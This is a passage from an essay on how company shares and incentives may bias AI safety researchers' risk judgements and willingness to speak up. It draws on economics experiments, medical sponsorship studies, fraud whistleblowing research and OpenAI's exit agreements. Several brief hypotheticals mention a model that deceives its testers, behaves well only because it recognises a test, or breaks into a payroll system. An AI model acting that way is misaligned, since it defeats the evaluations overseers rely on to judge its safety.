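where θ measures how much people vary in their taste for money compared with how much they vary in their care for the cause. The larger the payment, the less a good deed reveals about the person who does it.

With a simple cost of a²/2 and no fear of looking greedy (β = 0), the average contribution is

average v + (average m)·y + α·ρ(y)

In one of the cases that Bénabou and Tirole plot, the average v is 4, the average m is 3, θ is 0.2 and α is 44. Some payments then reduce contributions:

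| Payment (y) | Due to caring and money (4 + 3y) | Due to reputation (44 × ρ) | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 19 | 22.0 | 41.0 |
| 7 | 25 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 34 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 13 | 43 | 5.7 | 48.7 |

A payment of 5 halves the credit people get for contributing. The money adds 15 to the average contribution, but the loss of credit subtracts 22, so contributions fall from 48 to 41. They don't return to 48 until the payment reaches about 13. This result depends on people caring heavily about reputation, which accounts for 44 of the original 48. If reputation accounted for 20 instead of 44, a payment of any size would raise contributions.

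In this example v never changes. People care about the cause as much as before but have less to gain from showing it. Payment hasn't crowded out the moral motive itself, and a blood bank could reverse the effect by giving donors another way to show that they care. Bénabou and Tirole also suggest a version in which the onlooker is the same person later on, who remembers what she did better than why. A safety researcher who has collected a bonus for every warning she wrote may come to doubt that she was ever worried, which would be closer to a real loss of motivation.

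The theory implies that a payment should work better when nobody is watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in an experiment, published in 2009, in which people earned donations for a charity by repeatedly pressing keys on a keyboard. Paying participants in addition to the charity made them work harder in private, but not when others would learn what they had done. The review by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes includes a study of 217 volunteer firefighters in the United States with a similar result. Small stipends increased turnout among volunteers who cared little about their image, but had no clear effect on those who cared about it.

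### Rewards that brought in more blood

Blood banks that offer rewards have mostly benefited from them. *Will There Be Blood* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and reported a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. The proportion of people who turned up but were ineligible to donate did not rise. A substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered no reward, so the total blood supply grew by less than donations at the drives offering rewards.

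Titmuss's fears about blood quality haven't held up well either. In *When field studies diverge from lab experiments*, Macis describes several studies that checked whether donors were ineligible or whether blood banks later discarded their blood because of infection. None found evidence that rewards had made the blood less usable.

The best test of crowding out is what people do after the reward ends. In *Time for Blood*, Lacetera and Macis (2012) studied a law that gave blood donors paid leave from work. Donors gave more often while they were eligible for the leave and continued to do so after they lost eligibility, perhaps because they had formed a habit. This is the opposite of what Deci found with puzzles and what happened to punctuality in Haifa.

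One result does favour Titmuss. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim's *Rewarding Altruism*, a field experiment with gift cards, again found that rewards increased donations overall. But people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received nothing. According to Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011), these donors got the card after they had given blood and may have felt that it undermined their altruistic intention. By contrast, surprise rewards made almost no difference to people's interest in puzzles. An unexpected payment doesn't make a puzzle less fun, but it may annoy a donor who meant to give her blood and now feels she has sold it.

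Payment seemed to put off the women in Gothenburg, although rewards attracted donors elsewhere. The Swedish result may be a fluke. The type of reward may also matter, since cash looks more like a wage than a gift card or a day off does. Or payment may attract some people and repel others. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which money brought in new blood donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for nothing. A blood bank can accept fewer donations from its regular donors if the total goes up. A similar shift would be worse for an AI lab, because the people who would have done the safety work anyway may also be the most likely to notice a problem that nobody has asked them to look for.

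### Incentives and conscience together

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty economic experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. They found that the effects of incentives and moral motives often don't simply add together, although most economic models assume they do. The two can be substitutes, where each has less effect when the other is stronger, or complements, where each strengthens the other. Substitution was more common, but just under a third of the studies found some reinforcement, or crowding in.

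One of the experiments shows how a successful incentive can hide a loss of public spirit. Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala asked 192 German students to contribute to a common fund. A purely selfish student would have put in 25 units, but the average was 37, so public spirit seems to have added about 12. The experimenters then offered a large bonus to the highest contributor in each group. The bonus raised the selfish contribution to 50, and the students gave 53 on average. The average contribution therefore rose by 16 units, but the part beyond self-interest fell from about 12 to 3.

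The effect of an incentive also depends on what people think of the person who sets it. In a game run by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, an investor sent money to a partner, who decided how much to send back. Some investors could threaten a fine if they got back too little. When investors used the threat to demand most of the gains, partners sent back far less than when investors chose not to threaten them. When investors asked for half or less, the threat did not significantly reduce what partners sent back. Partners seem to have resented the greedy demands more than the fine itself.

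Incentives can strengthen moral motives when people see them as support for a shared rule. Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran a game with Colombian villagers in which they could take more than their fair share of a common resource. A small fine for taking too much reduced what they took by more than the size of the fine could explain, perhaps because it reminded them what the group expected. In a Swiss experiment, a mild penalty had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance improved considerably when participants had voted for it. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan cooperated more after hearing that others would be penalized for not cooperating, even though they faced no penalty themselves. They seem to have been willing to cooperate but afraid that others would take advantage of them. A researcher might likewise be more willing to spend an extra month on testing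 if she knew that other teams couldn't skip it.

Nearly all these experiments involve sharing or cooperation, where people already have public-spirited motives that payment could weaken. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore say it is hard to judge how common such effects are in the wider economy. Frey and Jegen surveyed evidence from many countries and areas of life, and concluded that crowding effects are real and can in specific cases outweigh the ordinary effect of a price. Their conclusion does not settle which cases those are, and AI labs differ from most of the settings economists have studied.

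### Paying for, beside or against a moral act

Most of these studies rewarded people for a moral act or penalized them for failing to do it. AI labs rarely pay researchers that way. Suppose a researcher finds signs that a new model deceives its testers, and reporting them will delay the model's release. The lab could pay her $1,000 for each such report, which would reward the moral act directly. It could instead pay her a high salary for a job that sometimes requires such reports, but not pay her for the reports themselves. Or it could give her shares that fall in value when she reports a problem, so she would lose money by doing the moral act.

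The economist Thomas Schelling recalled that when he was a young official in the White House in the early 1950s, he and his colleagues often worked late on Fridays and came back on Saturday mornings because they knew that the work was important. Being on salaries did no apparent damage to their dedication. Then the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and the Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". Bowles and Polanía-Reyes tell the story as an example of an incentive that backfired. It is only an anecdote, though, and whoever called the meetings may have stopped because they now cost money.

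Fewer studies look at pay that accompanies a moral act without directly rewarding it, but their findings are fairly reassuring about fixed salaries. In a German experiment, students playing employees worked considerably harder when their employers could offer only a fixed wage than when employers could choose to pay by results. In another study, workers who had returned favours in a laboratory game responded well to an unexpected rise in their fixed pay. High pay can evidently produce goodwill, but that goodwill is directed at the employer. A researcher who feels grateful to her lab may find it harder to tell its managers that they are about to do something dangerous.

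Performance pay seems more likely to do harm, even outside the work it rewards. Stephen Burks and colleagues had 252 bicycle messengers in Switzerland and the United States play a game in which one player could trust another, who could then cooperate or take advantage. Messengers whose firms paid them by performance were 12 to 15% more likely to take advantage of a player who had trusted them. The game had nothing to do with delivering parcels, so they may have carried a habit over from work. Selfish people may also be more likely to choose firms that pay by performance, although the researchers found the difference in a sample restricted to limit this problem. Company shares fall somewhere between a salary and a messenger's piece rate.

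Pay that comes with safety work could also weaken the signal a researcher sends by choosing it. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the damage to reputation can be greatest when a good deed stops costing money and becomes profitable. A researcher who leaves a well-paid job to do safety research on a charity's salary shows that she cares. If she does the same research at a lab and becomes a millionaire, her colleagues can't infer much about her motives, and eventually she may be unsure of them herself. Giving some of the money away might help, as it seemed to in Gothenburg, and some lab employees have pledged to donate their shares. But Bénabou and Tirole warn that people may be reluctant to turn down money in public, because others could suspect them of wanting applause.

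When people lose money by acting morally, fewer of them will do it, even if they care as much as ever. In the numerical example above, charging people 1 for each unit they contribute lowers the average contribution from 48 to 43.3. The direct effect of the cost accounts for 3 of the 4.7 drop. The rest occurs because contributors get less credit, since onlookers can't tell whether a contributor cares a lot about the cause or just cares little about money. If people also dislike looking greedy, however, the sacrifice improves their reputation. A researcher who asks for a delay that would cost her a lot of money is more believable than one who earns a bonus by asking.

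There is very little evidence on the separate question of whether people eventually care less about acting morally when they are paid not to. The closest experiment in the review is by Andrew Schotter and colleagues, who had pairs of students divide a sum of money. One student proposed a split, and both got nothing if the other refused it. When the students learned that low earners would be excluded from the second round, they offered less and accepted less. Schotter and colleagues thought competition had given them an excuse for behaviour they would otherwise have found hard to justify. But a student who still valued fairness might have done the same to reach the second round.

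People can also avoid facing a conflict between their interests and their principles by choosing not to find out about it. In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, participants could choose not to learn how their decisions would affect somebody else. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know, and then took the selfish option. A researcher with a fortune in shares could similarly decide that the last round of tests isn't necessary, without giving up any of her principles.

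## How a financial stake biases judgements of risk

A researcher is less likely to notice her own motivated reasoning about the tests she ran than to notice that she skipped a round of tests. She may want to prevent a catastrophe as much as ever, so if a colleague asked whether she had put money ahead of safety, she would sincerely say no.

A financial stake can bias a researcher's judgement of risk only when the evidence allows more than one reading. Wishful thinking would have little effect if, for example, the model had just broken into the company's payroll system. When the evidence is ambiguous, she looks harder for flaws in the results she dislikes, or gives those results less weight. She then reaches a conclusion that suits her, with reasons she would happily defend in public.

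### Choosing not to know

People can also influence their conclusions earlier, by avoiding information. In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, each player chose between option A, which paid her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When players could see all the payments, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger gained four. In another version, a coin flip had decided whether to swap the stranger's two payments. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Players could find out with one free click, but about half didn't. Among all players for whom the payments hadn't been swapped, only 37% chose B.

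Not clicking also took less effort, which could explain part of the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two paper folders that took equal effort to open, and arranged the payments so that nobody could tell who had chosen what. The share choosing B fell from 78% to 22% when the payments were hidden, though the study had only 27 decision-makers. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) pooled 56 such comparisons with 6,531 participants and found that 40% of people avoided the information and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points. That is less than half the drop that Dana, Weber and Kuang found, but still considerable given how easily people could find out.

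Testing whether an AI model is dangerous can take weeks and a lot of computing power. A researcher who skips a test can therefore give a respectable reason for it, and neither she nor her manager can easily tell whether that is her real reason.

### One lawsuit, two readings

Bias can persist even when people have all the evidence and are rewarded for judging it accurately. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half played the plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000, and half played the defendant. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge who had read the same file awarded, and they earned money or course credit for guessing well. In the ordinary version of the exercise, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The students had nothing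 to gain from bluffing, so they probably believed their guesses.

The pairs then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. In the ordinary version, 35% failed to agree. Other students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and only 4% of pairs failed to agree. The instructions also told them that judges often rule less favourably than the parties expect, so some may have adjusted their guesses because of that warning rather than the list. But in earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

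*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. A 1995 version of the experiment supports this explanation. Participants who learned which side they were on only after reading the file made less biased predictions, presumably because they had no side to favour while they read.

These students had little money at stake, which complicates the case against company shares, because people can be biased simply by belonging to a side. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a football game between their universities, and each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did. Professional training doesn't seem to prevent this kind of bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements when they represent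 a client. An AI researcher without any shares still has an employer, friends on the team and perhaps two years of work invested in the model. Taking away researchers' shares would remove one source of bias, but nobody knows how much of the total bias comes from it.

### Advisers who learn their commission first

Experiments on commissions come closer to isolating the effect of money. In 2020 Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen reported that advisers gave more self-serving advice when they learned of their commission before assessing the products rather than after. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia developed this idea in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* (2023), using experiments with 9,323 advisers.

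Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40% chance. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from B. One of the two products carried a 15-cent commission, which she received if she recommended it.

Suppose the commission is for B and the draw pays nothing. A bad product pays nothing three times as often as a good one, so the probability that B is good falls from 50% to 25%. B's chance of paying the client is now 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, and the adviser should recommend A. But if she disregards this one draw, B's chance is still 60%, the same as A's, and she can recommend B and take the commission with a clear conscience.

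Many advisers seem to have done something like this. After a draw that conflicted with their commission, their stated beliefs about B stayed closer to 50% than after a draw that suited it. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia randomly assigned the order of information, advisers who saw the draw before learning about the commission gave better advice. The order made no difference when the adviser and client had the same interests.

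The experimenters also let advisers choose the order in which they saw the draw and the commission. Everyone would eventually see both, yet 30% paid to see the draw first and 41% paid to see the commission first. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first recommended the product with the commission 19 to 20 percentage points more often. The gap disappeared among advisers who didn't get their preferred order, so it can't be explained just by dishonest people choosing one order and honest people the other. Some advisers apparently knew the commission might tempt them and paid to see the draw first to protect themselves.

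An AI lab can't easily copy this protection, because a researcher knows about her shares long before she reads any test result. She is always like the adviser who sees the commission first. Her stake is also much larger than 15 cents, though less direct. The adviser was sure to receive her commission if she recommended the product that carried it, whereas one researcher's opinion may not affect the share price at all.

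Having little influence only partly protects a researcher against bias. It lowers her exposure when she is deciding whether to speak up, but if she holds $5 million in shares, she may want to believe that her company's models are safe even if nobody will ever ask her opinion. If she has no influence over the decision, she also faces no consequences for misjudging the risk.

### Sponsored trials and free lunches

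Medicine provides field evidence from professionals whose judgements affect other people's safety. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 of the other studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and about 67 would reach favourable conclusions. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the difference in results and low for the difference in conclusions.

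The review contains very little evidence on harms, the closest parallel to AI risk. Only four papers compared sponsored and other studies on harms, and the estimate is so imprecise that sponsored studies might have reported favourable results anywhere from a third less often to almost three times as often.

Sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). A manufacturer can get favourable results without anyone misreading data, by comparing its drug with a weak rival or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. It may also pay for trials mainly when it has good reason to expect success. A better sign that results were interpreted too generously, whether sincerely or not, is that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those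 of independent studies. If 90 of 100 independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, only about 75 of 100 sponsored studies would.

AI labs are in a similar position when they test their own models, because they choose many of the tests and write up the results. But the Cochrane review compares sources of funding, not the scientists' personal wealth, and a salaried employee with no shares could have written the same generous conclusion to please her employer.

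In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues reported that American doctors who had accepted a single meal from a drug's maker, typically worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often than doctors who hadn't. Sales representatives may prefer to buy lunch for doctors who already like the drug, so the meals may not have caused the difference. Trainee doctors, like the students with the lawsuit, saw bias more readily in others than in themselves. In a 2001 survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% of trainees said that drug promotion didn't affect their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors.

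### Does a good cause excuse bad conduct?

Some AI labs present safety as their purpose, which might weaken the influence of money on their employees but could also strengthen it. Moral licensing is the tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good, and employees might feel freer because of their employer's good deeds.

List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 people online to transcribe images. They paid part of the wage in advance, so workers could take the money and leave, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. Cheating was 20% more common among workers who learned that the employer was donating to UNICEF's education programmes. The published version, based on more than 1,500 workers, reports a 24% increase.

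In a second experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, List and Momeni turned part of workers' wages into a donation. Cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage, and by 53% when they redirected 29%. But these workers also lost pay, and may have cheated because they resented it.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that the main effect in the 2017 draft was statistically significant only when the employer said it was donating on behalf of the workers. Their own experiment gave the opposite result. They hired online workers to make market research calls to numbers the researchers secretly owned, so they could check which calls the workers had made. Workers who had read about the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer of their five calls on average, about the same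 improvement as from signing an honour code, but were no less likely to claim bonuses they hadn't earned.

*Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) found that firms polluted about 14% more after their chief executive won a prestigious award, and that the increase was larger where the executive had more equity-based pay. The paper suggests that the award makes executives feel entitled to act less responsibly, and that their shares give them a financial reason to do so. However, awards often go to the heads of successful firms, and growing firms may pollute more anyway.

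The wording that led to the most cheating gave workers personal credit for a good deed, and a researcher who joins a lab to make AI safe gives herself similar credit. She might then feel that she has done her part and needn't insist on another week of testing. But she would be undermining the cause she takes credit for. That should be harder to excuse than the transcribers' cheating, which didn't harm the children the donation was meant to help. Licensing at AI labs is plausible, but because two field experiments had opposite results, it is much less well supported than biased reading of evidence.

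### Reading a model's test results

Risk evaluators often work with vague thresholds and mixed evidence. A lab may promise extra protections once a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, without defining "substantially". A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge may overstate the model's ability if it saw the answers in training, and a low score may understate it if the testers gave it poor instructions. Both doubts are reasonable, but an evaluator with a financial stake in the lab would question high scores more often than low ones.

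A small addition to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much this could matter:

odds of danger after a result = odds before × Lʷ

L is how many times more likely a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe, and w is the weight the evaluator gives that result. A fair evaluator sets w at 1 for every result. Suppose a motivated evaluator gives full weight to reassuring results but half weight (w = 0.5) to worrying ones. Suppose also that both evaluators start at a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, and that each worrying result should double the odds of danger and each reassuring one should halve them.

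| Test results | Fair reader's estimate of danger | Motivated reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 worrying, 3 reassuring | 50% | 26% |
| 10 worrying, 10 reassuring | 50% | 3% |
| 10 worrying, none reassuring | 99.9% | 97% |

The numbers in the table are invented, and real test results are rarely independent. But the table shows why more testing may not correct the bias. Each generous reading has a small effect, but twenty mixed results read this way make the evaluator nearly certain that the model is safe. When every result is worrying, the same bias hardly matters. A stake in the company is therefore most likely to distort judgements of models near a threshold, where the evaluator's judgement is most needed.

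Owning shares can also encourage beliefs that make a model sound more dangerous. Investors pay for capability, so an employee with shares may be quick to believe that her company's model is extraordinarily powerful. The most convenient view for a shareholder is probably that AI will be immensely powerful and that her company can control it.

No published data appear to isolate the effect of equity on AI researchers' estimates of risk. A survey that found lower estimates in industry than in universities wouldn't isolate it, because people who worry less about AI may be more willing to join a lab. Lab employees may also know about unreleased models and safeguards that academics haven't seen. And some outside researchers have grants to study AI's dangers, which gives them a stake in the opposite conclusion. Comparing colleagues at Anthropic would be more informative, since two people in the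 same job can have equity worth very different amounts if one joined a year earlier. But the person who joined earlier may have had different views from the start.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Motivated reasoning can also affect beliefs about a whole company's strategy. Many people at the leading labs argue that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not they do. They also say that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that a lab that has them can influence the rest of the industry. They conclude that a careful company should stay at the frontier and must sell products to pay for it.

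The conclusion that a lab protects the public by keeping its lead suits a shareholder, because the same strategy raises the value of her shares. It can also justify rejecting almost any delay, because the lab might lose its lead and, with it, some of its influence over safety.

A belief that serves someone's financial interest may still be true. A doctor who owns shares in a vaccine company can be right that the vaccine works. Many people also accepted the argument for staying at the frontier of AI development before they had any shares. Anthropic's founders started the company on much the same reasoning in 2021, when its shares were worth a tiny fraction of today's price.

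Shares can't have caused a belief that a researcher held before she owned them, but they may stop her from giving it up. A researcher who joined a lab in 2022 because she expected competitors to copy its precautions has had four years to see whether they did. If they didn't, she should now be less confident in the strategy, but her shares give her a reason to stay confident. Her colleagues' agreement shouldn't reassure her much, since people who doubted the strategy were less likely to take a job there.

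Outsiders can learn less from a person's belief when it is convenient for her to hold it. Suppose a disinterested expert would accept the argument 70% of the time if it were sound and 30% of the time if it weren't. Her agreement should raise an undecided outsider's confidence in the argument from 50% to 70%. If a shareholder would accept it 90% of the time if it were sound and 70% of the time if it weren't, her agreement should raise that confidence only to 56%. The outsider would learn more by examining the premises, such as whether rivals copy a leading lab's precautions, and whether safety research on slightly older models is nearly as useful as research on the newest ones.

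## Whether company shares keep employees quiet

A researcher who has read the test results fairly and thinks a model is dangerous still has to tell someone. Objecting in a meeting may annoy her manager and cost her colleagues money, and going to a regulator or a newspaper may end her career. Her shares give her another reason to keep quiet, but their effect is hard to measure because nobody records the concerns that employees never raise. The best-known evidence comes from companies accused of misstating their accounts.

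### Stock options at companies that misreported

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines 784 cases of alleged financial misreporting at 663 firms, drawn from shareholder lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2011. The cases covered 1,243 years of alleged violations, and the comparison group was every other firm in a database of executive pay (Columbia Business School, 2016).

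The researchers wanted to know how many stock options these firms gave rank-and-file employees, meaning staff below the top executives. Firms usually misreport to raise their share price. Options gain value as the price rises, so employees who hold them profit as long as the misreporting stays hidden. Posner (2016) gives the main averages.

| Firms and period | Options granted to rank-and-file staff (% of all shares) |
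|---|---|
| Misreporting firms, before the violation | 2.17 |
| Misreporting firms, from the violation until its discovery | 2.49 |
| Misreporting firms, after discovery | 1.67 |
| Comparison firms | 1.62 |
| Violators with a whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37 |
| Violators without a whistleblower, during the violation | 2.44 |

Violators without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. Both groups granted less than the 2.49% average, presumably because that average also covers the time between the violation and its discovery. Employees at the violators without a whistleblower also held more options in total, equal to 6.14% of the company's shares, compared with 3.47% at the others.

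Rajgopal said in the business school's announcement that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. The paper is more cautious and, as Posner reports, describes its evidence as "circumstantial" because the researchers couldn't observe why employees spoke up or kept quiet.

The averages give some reason for that caution. Before the violation began, misreporting firms already granted 0.55 percentage points more than the comparison firms, nearly two-thirds of the eventual 0.87-point gap. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect the kind of company that misreports. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) reports an excess of only 14% over other companies. The raw averages imply 54%, so the lower figure may adjust for differences between the firms.

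Morris also reports that only about 10% of the companies had a whistleblower, so the 78% difference is based on roughly 66 firms. And the study could include only companies that got caught. If options kept staff completely silent at some firms, those firms may never have been sued, and the study would understate the effect.

### Sloan's criticism and reverse causation

In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". He argued that ruling out other explanations and understanding the employees' motives would take further research.

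It is puzzling that each employee would have received so little. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 2,000 rank-and-file employees. The rise from 2.17% to 2.49% would give them options on another $3.2 million of stock, or $1,600 each, and an option is worth less than the share it covers. That is a small bribe for hiding a fraud, and most of it would go to people who knew nothing about the accounts. A manager who wanted to buy silence would do better to favour the finance department, but company-wide averages can't show whether any managers did.

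The fraud may also have led companies to grant the options for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. A company that hides poor results is often short of cash, and options let it pay people without spending any. Employees are also more willing to accept options while the share price is inflated than after the scandal. In addition, American accounting rules changed around 2005, in the middle of the period, to require companies to count options as an expense. Many companies then granted fewer, which could account for part of the drop to 1.67%.

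Low option holdings could also result from whistleblowing, or from the suspicions that lead to it. A bookkeeper who notices invented sales might expect the share price to collapse, so she exercises her options, sells the shares and then calls a regulator. If several colleagues do the same, the company will have both a whistleblower and low option holdings, but the holdings will have fallen because employees stopped trusting the accounts. New grants could also fall if an internal complaint brought in lawyers and the company suspended its option scheme. Precise dates would help, because grants that were already low well before the first complaint could not be a result of it.

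Company size might produce the same pattern with no causation in either direction. Large companies tend to grant a smaller percentage of their stock, and they have more employees who might report something. Adjusting for size helps, but it can't remove every difference between a firm of 500 people and one of 50,000.

### Experiments with managers

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to different kinds of pay. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock, which the holder can't yet sell, with unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when a large reward for whistleblowing was available, but it could make whistleblowing systems less effective when there was no such reward.

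A manager who can't sell her shares presumably expects to bear the full loss if their price falls after she reports a problem, unless a reward makes up for it. Anthropic's employees are in much the same position during the lock-up, and safety concerns about a model seldom qualify for the awards that American law offers for reporting securities fraud.

Scheetz, Wall and Wilson ran a larger test in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper they were still revising. They recruited 211 people who had received stock options, most of them managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets, which makes profits look higher. Options make up about 80% of this manager's yearly pay. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud on an anonymous hotline.

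The researchers varied whether a quarter of the options would vest the next day or in four years, and whether the options gave the right to buy a $30 share for $20 or $40. People about to receive valuable options were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04, though they should have been the least willing if options simply kept people quiet. People with worthless options that were years from vesting averaged 5.80, and the other two groups averaged about 5.5.

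Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with valuable options want to stop the fraud before it does more damage to the company. They also suggest that someone who plans to sell their stock first has little to lose by reporting. Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, although most of those asked recognised this as insider trading. But people who intended to sell were no more likely than others to intend to report, so this explanation isn't well supported either.

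A separate group of 216 employees, who read a version without options, averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for all the option holders. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which Scheetz and colleagues took as support for Sloan. The support is weak because, by the usual calculation, their data are compatible with options doing anything from slightly raising willingness to report to lowering it by nearly half a point. More than half of the comparison group had also held stock options at some point in their careers.

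All these answers are intentions, which people can state without risk. The average answer was nearly 6 out of 7, but only about a tenth of misreporting companies had a whistleblower. That gap is hard to explain, even though an anonymous hotline is much easier to use than a regulator. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) also found that longer vesting made people in public companies more willing to report, whereas shorter vesting did so in private companies. Anthropic moved from one category to the other in November, but this result is not a sound basis for predicting that its employees became more outspoken as a result of the move.

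The form of pay may matter more than the amount. *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) used detailed pay records and found that companies with relatively well-paid accounting staff tended to publish better financial reports. Reports tended to be worse when those staff had contingent rather than fixed pay. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting. These are correlations, and well-run companies may both pay well and report accurately. But the findings fit the earlier evidence that a high salary does less harm than pay that varies with results.

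### Why a safety worry is different from fraud

Accounting fraud is illegal, and an employee can often prove it with a few documents. Safety concerns about an AI model are often harder to prove. A researcher may think that two weeks of testing was too short, or that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, but her colleagues can look at the same evidence and disagree in good faith. The release may also be legal, and she may have no outside body to report it to.

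Weak evidence makes speaking up less worthwhile. Suppose that objecting would cost an accountant and a safety researcher $100,000 each, because they might lose their jobs and unvested shares. The accountant has forged invoices as evidence and a 60% chance of stopping the fraud, so she should speak up if stopping it is worth at least $167,000 to her. The researcher thinks she has a 50% chance of being right about the model and, if she is right, a 10% chance of convincing the company. That gives her a 5% chance of preventing harm, so preventing it must be worth at least $2 million to her. She would easily value it that highly if she expected a catastrophe, but might not if she only suspected that a test was a bit careless.

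The example leaves out any fall in the share price. The price is unlikely to fall if nobody listens to the researcher, but she may still face retaliation. For doubtful concerns, the threat of retaliation is therefore likely to silence people more than the prospect of a lower share price.

Other differences make silence less likely at an AI lab than at a fraudulent company. Managers who falsify accounts need everyone to keep the secret, whereas labs employ risk evaluators to look for dangers and report them. News of fraud reliably lowers a share price, but investors may welcome a safety delay, as they seemed to in November. Unsafe AI could also do much more harm than fraud, which should matter to people with strong safety motivation. But the options in the fraud study were tiny compared with the median holding of over $10 million at Anthropic. Nobody knows how these differences balance out,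 so the fraud research can't support a numerical estimate of how many AI researchers keep quiet.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once explicitly tied departing employees' shares to their silence. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that the company asked them to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. According to the Vox report, quoted in Willison (2024), the ban lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

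This was a threat to take back pay that people had already earned. It also meant that their loss would no longer depend on whether their criticism affected the share price. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested shares, and her criticism has a 1% chance of causing a delay that lowers the share price by 4%. Her expected loss is $800. If the company cancels her shares for speaking, she loses the full $2 million even if her criticism has no effect.

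Sam Altman apologised the day after the first report and said he hadn't known about the provision, but leaked documents made this harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and other senior executives had signed some of the papers that allowed the company to take back equity. Some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign, and most did. Vox also reported that OpenAI told one person who hesitated that he would be shut out of future share sales. Shares in a private company are worth little to an owner who can't sell them, so this threat could work even if OpenAI didn't cancel any shares.

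On 23 May OpenAI reversed the policy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes a message telling former employees that the company had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. In a statement that Quartz reproduced, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

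The company may well be right that it never took anyone's vested shares, but the agreement could still have had an effect, because a threat doesn't need to be carried out if everyone complies. The agreement may not have changed what people said while they worked there, since it applied on departure and many employees seem to have learned of it only then. Its clearest effect was on outsiders, who could no longer tell whether a former employee said nothing because she had no complaints or because she had signed.

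### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. He explained his decision on the web forum LessWrong, in a discussion another user had started about compensating him. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed when asked that he had $15 left for every $85 he gave up.

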